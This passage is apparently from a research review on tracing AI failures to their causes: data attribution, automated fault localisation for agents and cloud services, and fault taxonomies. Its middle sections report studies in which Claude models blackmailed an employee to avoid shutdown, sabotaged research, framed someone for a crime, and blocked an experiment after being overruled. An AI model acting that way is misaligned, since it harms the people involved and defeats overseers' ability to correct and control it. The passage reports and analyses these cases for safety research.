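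*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that influence estimates for deep networks often failed to match the results of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch to three sources. First, the formula describes a model that continues from its current parameters, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Second, the term that researchers add to make H usable also keeps the new model close to the old one. Third, training normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

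Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are good at estimating how a model would change if it dropped a training example while keeping its predictions close to its current ones. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled data, but less useful for root cause analysis, because an investigator wants to know whether the failure would have happened if the model had never been trained on the example.

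Even exact scores can mislead when the training data is repetitive. If a thousand documents reinforce the same bad behaviour, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score. The counterfactual test missed the dirty lens and the weak model for the same reason.

### Data attribution on large language models

Data attribution methods link a model's behaviour to its training data. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied one such method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined, among other cases, an assistant's reply that it did not consent to a shutdown. For the largest model, the most influential passage they found was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely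 shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply.

The evidence that the scene with Hal explains the reply is thin. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text. The reply came from an assistant with further training, but their calculation covered only the model before that training. They also checked their estimates against the substitute question that Bae and colleagues had described, so the checks don't show what retraining without the scene would have done. A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in simplifying H, uncertainty about whether training had settled and, more fundamentally, the fact that a model's parameters can change without a change in its behaviour.

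Ilyas and Engstrom showed how much of the error in influence estimates comes from approximations. They fixed all the random choices in training and computed the exact influence by working backwards through every training step. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on instruction data several times, leaving out a different random 1% each time. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, as one would expect of a linear estimate. An investigator usually wants to remove every example with some suspect feature, which may change the model's behaviour far more than removing a random 1%.

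Answering each question with MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs. That is far less than one run per example, but still too much for a large model and many questions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents variants that need less computation to study many predictions at once, and tests them on a language model with 92 million parameters.

Nobody knows which documents in a real training corpus caused a given behaviour, so researchers test attribution methods by planting examples they can check for. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes a small set of harmful examples into a large harmless set and measures whether a method ranks the harmful ones first. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with about 4 billion parameters, so that only the documents containing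 those facts could have supplied the answers. The attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

Yu and colleagues found a cause and a partial cure. Standard methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it state the fact. The usual loss also plays down words that the model has learned well. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, then

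∇L_usual = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

where the log-odds loss is −log[p/(1 − p)]. For a word the model predicts with 99% probability, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds one. In one test, switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments in each document raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%.

The researchers then confirmed the benefit of the new loss by retraining on an existing set of facts. The model's accuracy fell by 8% when they removed the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest, and by 40% when they removed those that the log-odds version ranked highest. For EK-FAC, using log-odds and selecting the top words increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

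How well tracing works depends heavily on what the model has learned. Sindlinger and colleagues measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the feature they had removed in their retraining tests. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but never exceeded 35% for facts. In the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names. Some of these sentences may still have contributed to the model's answer, since a model can learn to favour "Paris" as an answer from any sentence about Paris.

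*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose the method that supports a claim they already want to make. Attribution is therefore best used to identify training data that may have caused a behaviour, which researchers can then test by retraining.

### Why Claude 4 models chose blackmail

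The most detailed public attempt to trace a commercial language model's behaviour back to its training concerns blackmail. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, placed the company's Claude models and others in fictional workplaces where they could act on their own. In one scenario, the model reads in company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs.

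Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post by Anthropic researchers, began with three hypotheses about the blackmail:

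1. *Faulty safety training.* The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. *Spillover.* Other parts of the training, such as those that teach skills, had generalised badly.
3. *A gap.* Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

Anthropic's researchers now attribute Claude 4's blackmail largely to a gap between its safety training and the test. Nearly all the safety data consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and could not act on its own, while the blackmail test gave it an email account and a goal. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would.

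Kutasov and colleagues tested how renaming the AI affected its behaviour. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training seemed to be partly tied to the character called Claude and to have less effect under another name. Even under the name Claude, the model still misbehaved fairly often.

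### What the treatments achieved

In their first attempt to fix the behaviour, the researchers generated scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The transcripts totalled about 30 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful action against the developers' intentions, fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

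They then improved the answers by instructing the model, while it generated them, to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted this instruction before training on the results. The AI in these transcripts still declined the bait, but more often explained its ethical reasons. With the best version of the instruction, misaligned behaviour fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% when they increased the data to about 85 million tokens.

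A much smaller set, 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, did just as well. These conversations included no emails to read and no threat to the AI. Kutasov and colleagues call this 28 times more efficient, which matches a comparison with the 85-million-token set. In the last step of the recipe, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When they removed that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no treatment.

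In another group of experiments, the researchers tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They further trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they are not comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%. In a further experiment on a smaller model, the advantage of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

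### Which results separate the hypotheses

A remedy that works does not show that its absence was the cause. The simulated car in the work of Bennaceur and colleagues hit far fewer children after the team changed when it braked, but the detector still had trouble seeing children. In the same way, thorough training in ethics might suppress blackmail whether the habit came from faulty rewards, from coding exercises or from novels. A result favours one hypothesis only if it would be less likely under the others. The main findings can be sorted on that basis:

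| Finding | Faulty safety training | Spillover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety data reduces misbehaviour | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Documents and stories reduce blackmail | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| A base model with light chat training blackmails in 65% of runs | Unexpected | Unexpected | Expected |
| Misbehaviour falls slightly during safety training | Unexpected | Possible | Expected |
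| Misbehaviour is higher under other names | Unexpected | Possible | Expected |

The large improvements in the first two rows do the least to distinguish between the hypotheses. The 65% baseline is the most informative number because that model had not been through reinforcement learning, so rewards cannot have directly trained it to blackmail. However, its chat training used transcripts from Anthropic's production training, which could have passed on some behaviours of the models that wrote them.

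The fourth row comes from the shorter public post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training, concentrating on safety data, on a smaller model. Misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail. But the run provides little evidence about spillover, because it mostly left out the training that might have spilled over. The shorter post lists only two hypotheses, that post-training rewards were faulty or that post-training failed to discourage what pretraining had taught, and doesn't include spillover as a separate possibility.

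A direct test of spillover would compare a model trained on the exercises that teach skills with one trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues say they normally run this kind of ablation, but they report none for these exercises. Their evidence against faulty safety training is therefore much better than their evidence against spillover.

Some results are also hard to explain by a gap in safety training. If the model had lacked only examples of such situations, training on 10,000 very similar ones should have fixed the behaviour, but this helped less than training on advice about other people's dilemmas. The researchers also tested whether the absence of tools mattered by adding tool definitions to the chat exercises used in reinforcement learning. Test scores improved somewhat faster, an effect they describe as small but significant. The tools were never useful in those exercises, so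 this was a weak test. Still, the results fit a lack of reasons to behave well better than a lack of situations, and "a gap in safety training" could mean either.

### The claim about internet text

Anthropic made a more specific claim in a post on X, saying it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was online writing in which AIs are evil and want to survive (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Ars Technica repeated the claim in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). In the more cautious technical post, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Their experiments added good stories but did not remove any bad ones.

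The post on X also stated that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. But the slight fall during the reduced training run and Sonnet 4's better behaviour under its own name both suggest that post-training had helped a little.

Testing the claim properly means removing the suspect text and pretraining again. Tice and colleagues had already done this in January 2026, though with much smaller models than Claude. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. One set of questions had matching documents in the added training data, and a second set had none:

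| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI cut the rate of misaligned choices on the first set by 14 points, to 31%, so such text contributes to the behaviour but is not its only source. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as portrayals of misaligned AI, so the drop reflects the effect of writing about AI as a whole. Adding more text about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on the first set and did not raise it on the second.

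The last row shows that how well a remedy works can be a poor guide to what caused the problem. Adding good examples cut misaligned choices by 36 points, more than twice the effect of removing the suspected cause. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that a shortage of good examples, or an excess of bad ones, explained nearly all the misbehaviour.

After identical post-training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and used two-option questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Their results make Anthropic's claim plausible as a partial explanation, but do not support the idea of a single original source.

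### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues warn against the most direct remedy, which is to train on scenarios like those in the test. This training reduced misaligned behaviour on the test but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment of other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who relies on it may remove the symptom that revealed the problem without fixing the problem itself, which is then harder to detect. The advice data did better on the separate assessment, which is a stronger argument for using it than its low misalignment score on the original test.

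Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differed in many other ways.

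According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures. In one fictional scenario, the model is an AI research assistant whose team has overruled its objection to an experiment on another model. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20. The Claude models told the team what they had done. Because the researchers deliberately looked for scenarios that provoke failures, the figures do not show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

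Blackmail and open disobedience on behalf of another model may have different causes. The disobedience might even be a side effect of teaching models to reason about ethics. Researchers could test this by training one model with the ethical advice and one without it, then running both through the new scenario.

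## Tests of tools that locate faults automatically

Training a second model can show whether a suspected cause matters, but somebody has to suspect it first. Fault localisation tools use the records of a failure to pick out the component, step or group of inputs where it probably began. They often give a ranked list of candidates.

Testing a tool requires failures whose origin is already known. In fault injection, researchers plant a fault themselves, such as an overloaded processor or a false statement in an agent's work, and record the failure that follows. Alternatively, they collect failures that arose without their help and ask experts to label the origin. They then count how often the tool's answer matches the known one. The usual score is top-k accuracy:

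top-k accuracy = (failures with the true origin in the first k places of the list) / (all failures)

How useful a tool appears can depend on k, the number of top-ranked answers counted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked the steps of 126 failed runs by AI agents, which averaged fewer than nine steps each. A keyword search ranked the labelled step first in 12.7% of runs, hardly better than the 11.9% for random choice. But it ranked that step in the top three in 65.9% of runs, compared with 34.6% for random choice. The researchers' own tool ranked it first in 37.5% of runs and in the top three in 77.8%. Either tool would help an engineer who can read three steps by hand, but an automatic repair that relied on the top answer would usually change the wrong step.

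### Weak slices and heatmaps

For models that classify images or rows of a table, the origin is often a slice on which the model does badly. Slice discovery methods search for such slices automatically. Suppose the fraud model's records have 20 columns, such as country and card type, with five possible values in each. There are 190 pairs of columns and 25 combinations of values for each pair, which makes 4,750 slices. Even if the model were equally accurate on all of them, about 240 would look significantly worse than average at the usual 5% level by chance. Engineers therefore discard tiny slices, set a stricter threshold and check the remaining slices on fresh data.

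For images, which have no columns to combine, a slice discovery tool can use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The tool groups the images by these numbers and ranks the groups by error rate. A person then works out what the images in the worst groups have in common. To test the tool, researchers can deliberately make a model worse on one slice, for instance by removing most night-time pictures of children from the training data, and check whether the tool ranks that slice near the top.

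HUDD, which Fahmy and colleagues introduced in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), groups only the images on which a model failed. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) explains the idea behind it: if two images fail for the same reason, the network should process them in a similar way. The procedure has five steps:

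1. For each failed image, HUDD calculates a heatmap for every internal layer of the network. Each entry scores how relevant one neuron was to the output.
2. It measures the distance between every two heatmaps from the same layer, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of neuron i for the two images. A thousand failed images make 499,500 pairs.
3. It starts with each image in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups.
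4. It repeats the grouping for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.
5. Engineers look at a few images from each group and infer the cause.

The tool can also choose new training images from an unlabelled pool. According to *HUDD* (2022), it picks those close to one of the groups. It then duplicates images at random until every group is the same size, so that a rare cause of failure gets as much weight in retraining as a common one.

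SAFE, a later tool from the same researchers, needs no access to the failing model's internals. It represents each failed image using a separate network trained on a large, general image collection, then looks for dense groups and leaves out images that fall outside them.

In its developers' case studies, HUDD helped engineers find gaps in the training set, missing categories in the model's output and limits in the simulator that had produced the images. The simulator's limits were a fault in the test equipment, and retraining the model might only have hidden them. The developers call HUDD's groups of images "root cause clusters", but the method only groups failures that the network processed alike, and a person has to identify the cause. Because the groups contain only failures, an engineer who notices that every image in a group is dark still has to check how the model does on other dark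 images.

### Naming the agent and the step

When a language-model agent fails, the record is a long log of messages and tool calls. In systems that divide the work among several agents, investigators must also work out which agent made the mistake.

In 2025 researchers published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes drawn from 150 logs of multi-agent systems. It covers poor system design, poor coordination and poor checking of results. For example, an agent may repeat a finished step, withhold information that another agent needs, or end the task too early.

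Such labels describe what happened in a run without establishing why it failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that MAST's checking failures are also frequent in successful runs. They give another example from a safety benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in a response from an online service, but 84.6% of the classified test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design rather than any special danger in such responses.

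Another benchmark from 2025, Who&When, asks for a location. It contains 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step:

decisive step = the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed

In 2025 the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results of 2026. Its tool, also called DeFA, links each step of a run to the earlier steps whose content it uses, lists suspicious steps and traces what later steps did with each error. A language model then judges which correction would have turned the failure into a success. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the answer at step 19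 was five instead of six. DeFA picked step 16, as the human labellers had.

Deng and colleagues also ran the three original Who&When methods with the same language model, GLM-5.2, and repeated the comparison on 300 runs with planted errors:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps | Right step, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
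| Read one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

A newer model that just reads the whole log finds the right step only slightly more often than the best 2025 method, so most of DeFA's gain comes from its procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also finds that accuracy on this task does not rise consistently with model size.

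When answers within three steps of the correct one are counted, reading the whole log does almost as well as DeFA, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it does better (72.8% against 69.0%). This measure is lenient because some runs are so short that a seven-step window covers most of the log. Still, a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway gains less from DeFA than its score for the exact step suggests.

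Log length also affects accuracy. Who&When has one set of fairly short logs from automatically generated systems and another of much longer logs from hand-built systems. The tool in *FALAT* (2026) found the right step in 46.0% of the short logs and 29.1% of the long ones, although it named the right agent slightly more often in the long ones.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

A language model that read the whole log found 69.7% of the planted errors in *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, but the same model found only 17.9% of the decisive steps in Who&When. To build *Who&When Pro*, its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. Each label has therefore been confirmed by a counterfactual test, unlike most expert labels. But each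 run contains a single error inserted into an otherwise successful run, whereas an agent that fails on its own may make several mistakes, recover from some and fail because of a combination of others.

The way researchers produce an error may also affect what it looks like. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), for example, picks a step at random and restarts the agent there with a prompt describing the desired error. An agent told to make an error may write differently from one that makes it by accident.

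The results of Duan and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. Their tool learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of words mark the decisive step. It found 90.9% of the planted errors in the text runs of *Who&When Pro*, and still found 86.8% when they masked the content words and removed the task description. Since the tool needed so little of the meaning, it probably relies on form. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it was right in 49.0% of runs, compared with 49.4% for always naming the last step.

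On TraceElephant, a set of 218 naturally occurring failures, the same method found the right step in only 27.1% of runs. This result is not directly comparable with the one on planted failures, because the planted set has far more runs to learn from and its logs average about six entries, compared with 27 steps in TraceElephant. The method found the right step in 59 of the TraceElephant runs, only slightly more than the 52 found by a general-purpose language model with no training on the task.

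### When experts disagree about the origin

Natural failures need human labels, and the labellers do not always agree. Three annotators produced the labels for TraceElephant, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes. Their agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

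so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The annotators later settled their differences by discussion, which gives every run a single label but does not show that the label is right.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) preserves experts' disagreements about what caused a failure. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. They disagreed about the steps in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, an expert who expects a web search will fault an agent for starting with code, while another finds that acceptable. The researchers conclude that single-answer benchmarks understate what language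 models can do, since a model may lose marks for an answer that a competent engineer would defend.

The argument is persuasive, but their experts also had a looser task, since two people can agree on which step was decisive and still disagree on how many others to mark. Differing definitions add to the disagreement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* records the origin of each failure, which it defines as the earliest departure that led to it, and warns that this may come before the decisive step. A low score on these benchmarks therefore reflects both the tool's mistakes and uncertainty about the correct answer, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

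### Language models as diagnosticians of cloud faults

Some failures begin in the software around a model. Large online services often consist of microservices, which are small programs that call one another. If one slows down, the programs that wait for it slow down too, and alarms go off in several places.

OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 cases from three business systems. For each case, a language model receives half an hour of measurements, call records and, for two of the systems, logs. The case asks for one or more of the fault's time, component and reason, and an answer counts only if every requested part is right. The strongest model in the original study solved 11.3% of cases.

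Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, raised this to 43.9% with one language model and 40.6% with another, compared with at most 15.2% for earlier methods using the same models. In their system, ordinary code finds the abnormal readings and condenses them into short evidence cards, one for each affected component and type of resource. The language model then reasons from the cards.

In one case, the cards pointed to two databases, two small programs and two machines that host such programs. The database spikes came at about 04:02, but the service as a whole did not degrade until 04:19, which ruled out the databases. One program had been using unusual amounts of processor time since 04:19, while another program on the same machine was normal. A fault in the machine would have affected both programs, so the model correctly identified the first program as the cause.

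Most of the remaining errors were errors of judgement. Among the failed cases with a single fault, the faulty component was missing from the evidence in only 22.5%. In 35%, the evidence included the faulty component, but the model chose one further down the chain with a stronger anomaly. In another 21% it gave the wrong reason, and in 14% it misread how the fault had spread. A different language model would not have helped much, because both models failed on 81% to 87% of the cases that either one failed. One of the earlier methods solved no more than 15.2% of cases, even though it started from measurements that engineers had selected as informative.

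The loudest symptom misleads simpler tools as well. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, divide top-k accuracy into two factors:

top-k accuracy = (share of failures with the true cause on the shortlist) × (share of those with the true cause in the first k places)

A tool may score 40% because it shortlists every cause but ranks most of them too low, or because it leaves 60% of them off the shortlist. Better ranking can help only in the first case.

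They applied this to microservices with planted faults and to industrial equipment such as water treatment plants. A shortlist of the 15 largest deviations from normal contained the true cause in 98% to 100% of the microservice cases, but in only 35% to 64% of the industrial ones. The planted microservice faults, such as an overloaded processor, push the faulty program's own readings far above normal, whereas a stuck valve may give a steady reading while the tanks below it overflow. A tool that has passed only the microservice test may therefore fail on industrial equipment.

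OpenRCA also makes diagnosis easier than it is in practice. The tool built by Wang and colleagues works from a fixed list of possible components and reasons, and is given the number of faults in each case. Cases with several faults still made up 41% of its failures on the largest of the three systems.

A tool can identify the right component and still explain the fault wrongly. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) therefore asked six language models for each fault's location, type and the path along which it had spread. They ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and sorted the models' mistakes into 16 kinds of reasoning failure. They supplied ready-made alerts and a map of the system so that difficulty reading raw data would not obscure the models' reasoning. However, another language model did the marking, and it may share some of the six models' blind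 spots.

### From a located step to an explanation

DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the one that spoiled the count of films, but this does not explain why the agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*. The table may have been badly formatted, the log may have grown too long, or the model may be poor at comparing lists. Each would need a different repair. Even for planted errors, DeFA found 80.3% of the steps but gave the right type of error in only 41.0% of runs. *Fine-MFA* (2026), a benchmark of 270 failures by agents that work with images, requires the source of the error, its type, the evidence for it and how it spread.

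The cause may also be a step missing from the log, such as a check that the agent never made. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows for such omissions and for several causes in one run. The tool starts from a user's complaint, traces possible causes backwards and uses a language model to predict which hypothetical repair would have resolved the complaint. On telecommunications tasks with several labelled causes, it found about a third more of the causes than the best rival did. But nobody carries out the repairs to check the language model's predictions.

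Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to run counterfactual tests, in which they freeze the agent partway through a task, change only the suspect part of its history, and let it continue. This requires a faithful copy of the frozen state, which can be hard to make. In one experiment, they saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restarted five copies of each with the same random seed. The five copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

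The saved copies lacked only the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every discrepancy. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, nor would checking only the final scores, which never differed. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how much such discrepancies would change a real agent's behaviour.

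An easier check is whether the diagnoses help improve the agent. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that turns past runs into written advice for an agent. The agent's accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same system's usual advice. The diagnoses were evidently useful on average, but a diagnosis can name the wrong step and still contain good advice.

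## Studies of faults and of engineers at work

A tool that finds planted faults will help engineers only if those faults resemble real ones. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) compared the two. It found 92 types of real fault, only 6 of which matched the artificial faults that researchers were planting in such systems at the time.

Researchers collect real faults from code repositories, incident reports, interviews and users' conversations. They do not change the systems they study, so they cannot test whether a failure would have happened without its suspected cause. They also see only failures that somebody noticed and recorded.

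### What code repositories record

Humbatova and colleagues read 477 discussions on Stack Overflow and 582 problem reports and code changes on GitHub. At least two researchers labelled each item with the cause of the problem, and they settled their 111 disagreements (10.5% of items) in meetings. Only 149 of the 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning, so much of the agreement may have been about which items to exclude.

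They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied another 226 examples. The share of each fault depended heavily on the source:

| Fault | Stack Overflow and GitHub | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Data array with the wrong dimensions | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| Wrong use of a library's functions | 6.7% | 0% |
| Missing preparation of the training data | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Unsuitable network structure | 0.7% | 6.6% |
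| Too little training data | 0% | 6.2% |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 0.7% | 5.3% |

Questions posted online tend to cover faults that a stranger can correct from a few lines of code, such as an array with the wrong dimensions, which often stops the program with an error message. They are less likely to reveal wrong labels, because the model still runs normally, or a shortage of data, which an online answer can't fix. The interviews had a different bias, because the interviewers asked specifically about training data, model structure and training settings.

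In a survey of 21 developers, 95% had met problems with training data, and 78% of those said the problems took a lot of effort to find and fix. For arrays with the wrong dimensions, 71% said the effort was low. This suggests that counting repository entries gives too much weight to faults that are easy to deal with.

Researchers still use these categories. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), for example, sorts its benchmark faults by them. But the categories predate language-model agents. For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues collected agent faults from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They read 4,341 posts and pieces of code and labelled 1,268 of them.

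On Stack Overflow, wrongly formatted data caused 2.2% of the agents' faults, compared with 25% in an earlier study of deep learning systems. Islam and colleagues attribute the difference to agents using models already trained by others. Wrongly implemented program steps caused 14.4% of the faults on Stack Overflow and 34.4% on GitHub, while limitations of outside libraries and services caused 10.8% and 3.3% respectively. Developers tend to ask questions on Stack Overflow while they are still building an agent, whereas GitHub mostly records repairs to existing agents.

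Crashes made up 60.6% of the effects on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub. Silent failures, in which the agent did not do the task and left no record of the failure, made up 1.6% and 5.6%. These low figures probably reflect what people report, because an agent that overlooks a film in a table does not crash, and its developer may never learn of the mistake. The number of posts has also fallen since 2023, which may mean only that developers now take their problems to ChatGPT.

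### Whether coders agree on the cause

In all these studies, people read a record and decide what caused the failure. To check these judgements, two coders label the same cases independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

In the study by Islam and colleagues, the two coders at first agreed only slightly on the Stack Overflow posts. They discussed their differences after each batch, and kappa rose to between 0.93 and 1.00, which shows that two people can learn to apply the same definitions. When they later coded GitHub issues, kappa was 0.94 for the type of fault but 0.71 for the root cause. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which covers 929 faults in the software that runs language models, also found root causes harder to identify than symptoms. Language models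 also have this difficulty. In *AutoEmpirical* (2025), the best one identified the root cause of only 49% of faults from issue reports, perhaps because the reports lacked the relevant code.

Even perfect agreement between coders can be weak evidence that their classifications are correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies incidents in which faulty measurements misled the people running an AI system, and a second engineer agreed with the author on all 20 incidents in a sample. Two coders who disagreed on 14% of all cases would still agree on every case in about 5% of samples that size. In one borderline case, a lighting-related error at the self-driving car company Waymo, both coders blamed a gap in the evaluation data because the record named that cause, but the record could have been wrong.

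A study's choice of cases can distort the share of failures it attributes to each cause, even when every label is right. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in systems with several AI components into 23 failure modes, with a kappa of 0.84 after the coders reconciled their differences. It includes only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out every failure whose cause nobody found. Suppose configuration faults and data faults are equally common, but engineers solve 90% of the configuration faults and only 30% of the data faults. Configuration faults would then make up 75% of the solved cases.

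A study's categories also determine which stages it can trace failures to. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) divides 156 incidents among infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. In a check of 31 incidents, agreement on the categories had a kappa of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). None of the four categories covers training data, so the results cannot show how many failures began there.

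### Incident databases and press reports

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, many from the press, of harm or near-harm caused by AI systems in use. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) compared 874 of its incidents with the concerns of developers who build software on other people's models. They also interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86. Most developers knew what could go wrong, but they often did too little about it while preparing a project and choosing a model. When such a project fails, a news report may describe the harm without mentioning how the developers chose the model.

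Press reports and code repositories yield different shares of each type of fault, partly because a repository entry starts from a defect a developer can repair, while a news story starts from a harm a journalist can describe. A wrongly shaped array that crashes a program during development hurts nobody and never reaches the news. A lender's unfair decisions may well reach the news, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the data, the model or the decision rule was at fault.

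Failure counts can differ between a repository and an incident database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If one faulty data filter causes 50 wrongful credit refusals, the repository may show a single repair, while an incident database could contain one entry, 50 or none.

Incident databases contain less information about causes than their size suggests. Some of their classification schemes describe why an incident happened, and others describe the harm it did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole AI Incident Database. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), information on causes is optional in that database, and the OECD's incident monitor does not explicitly require it.

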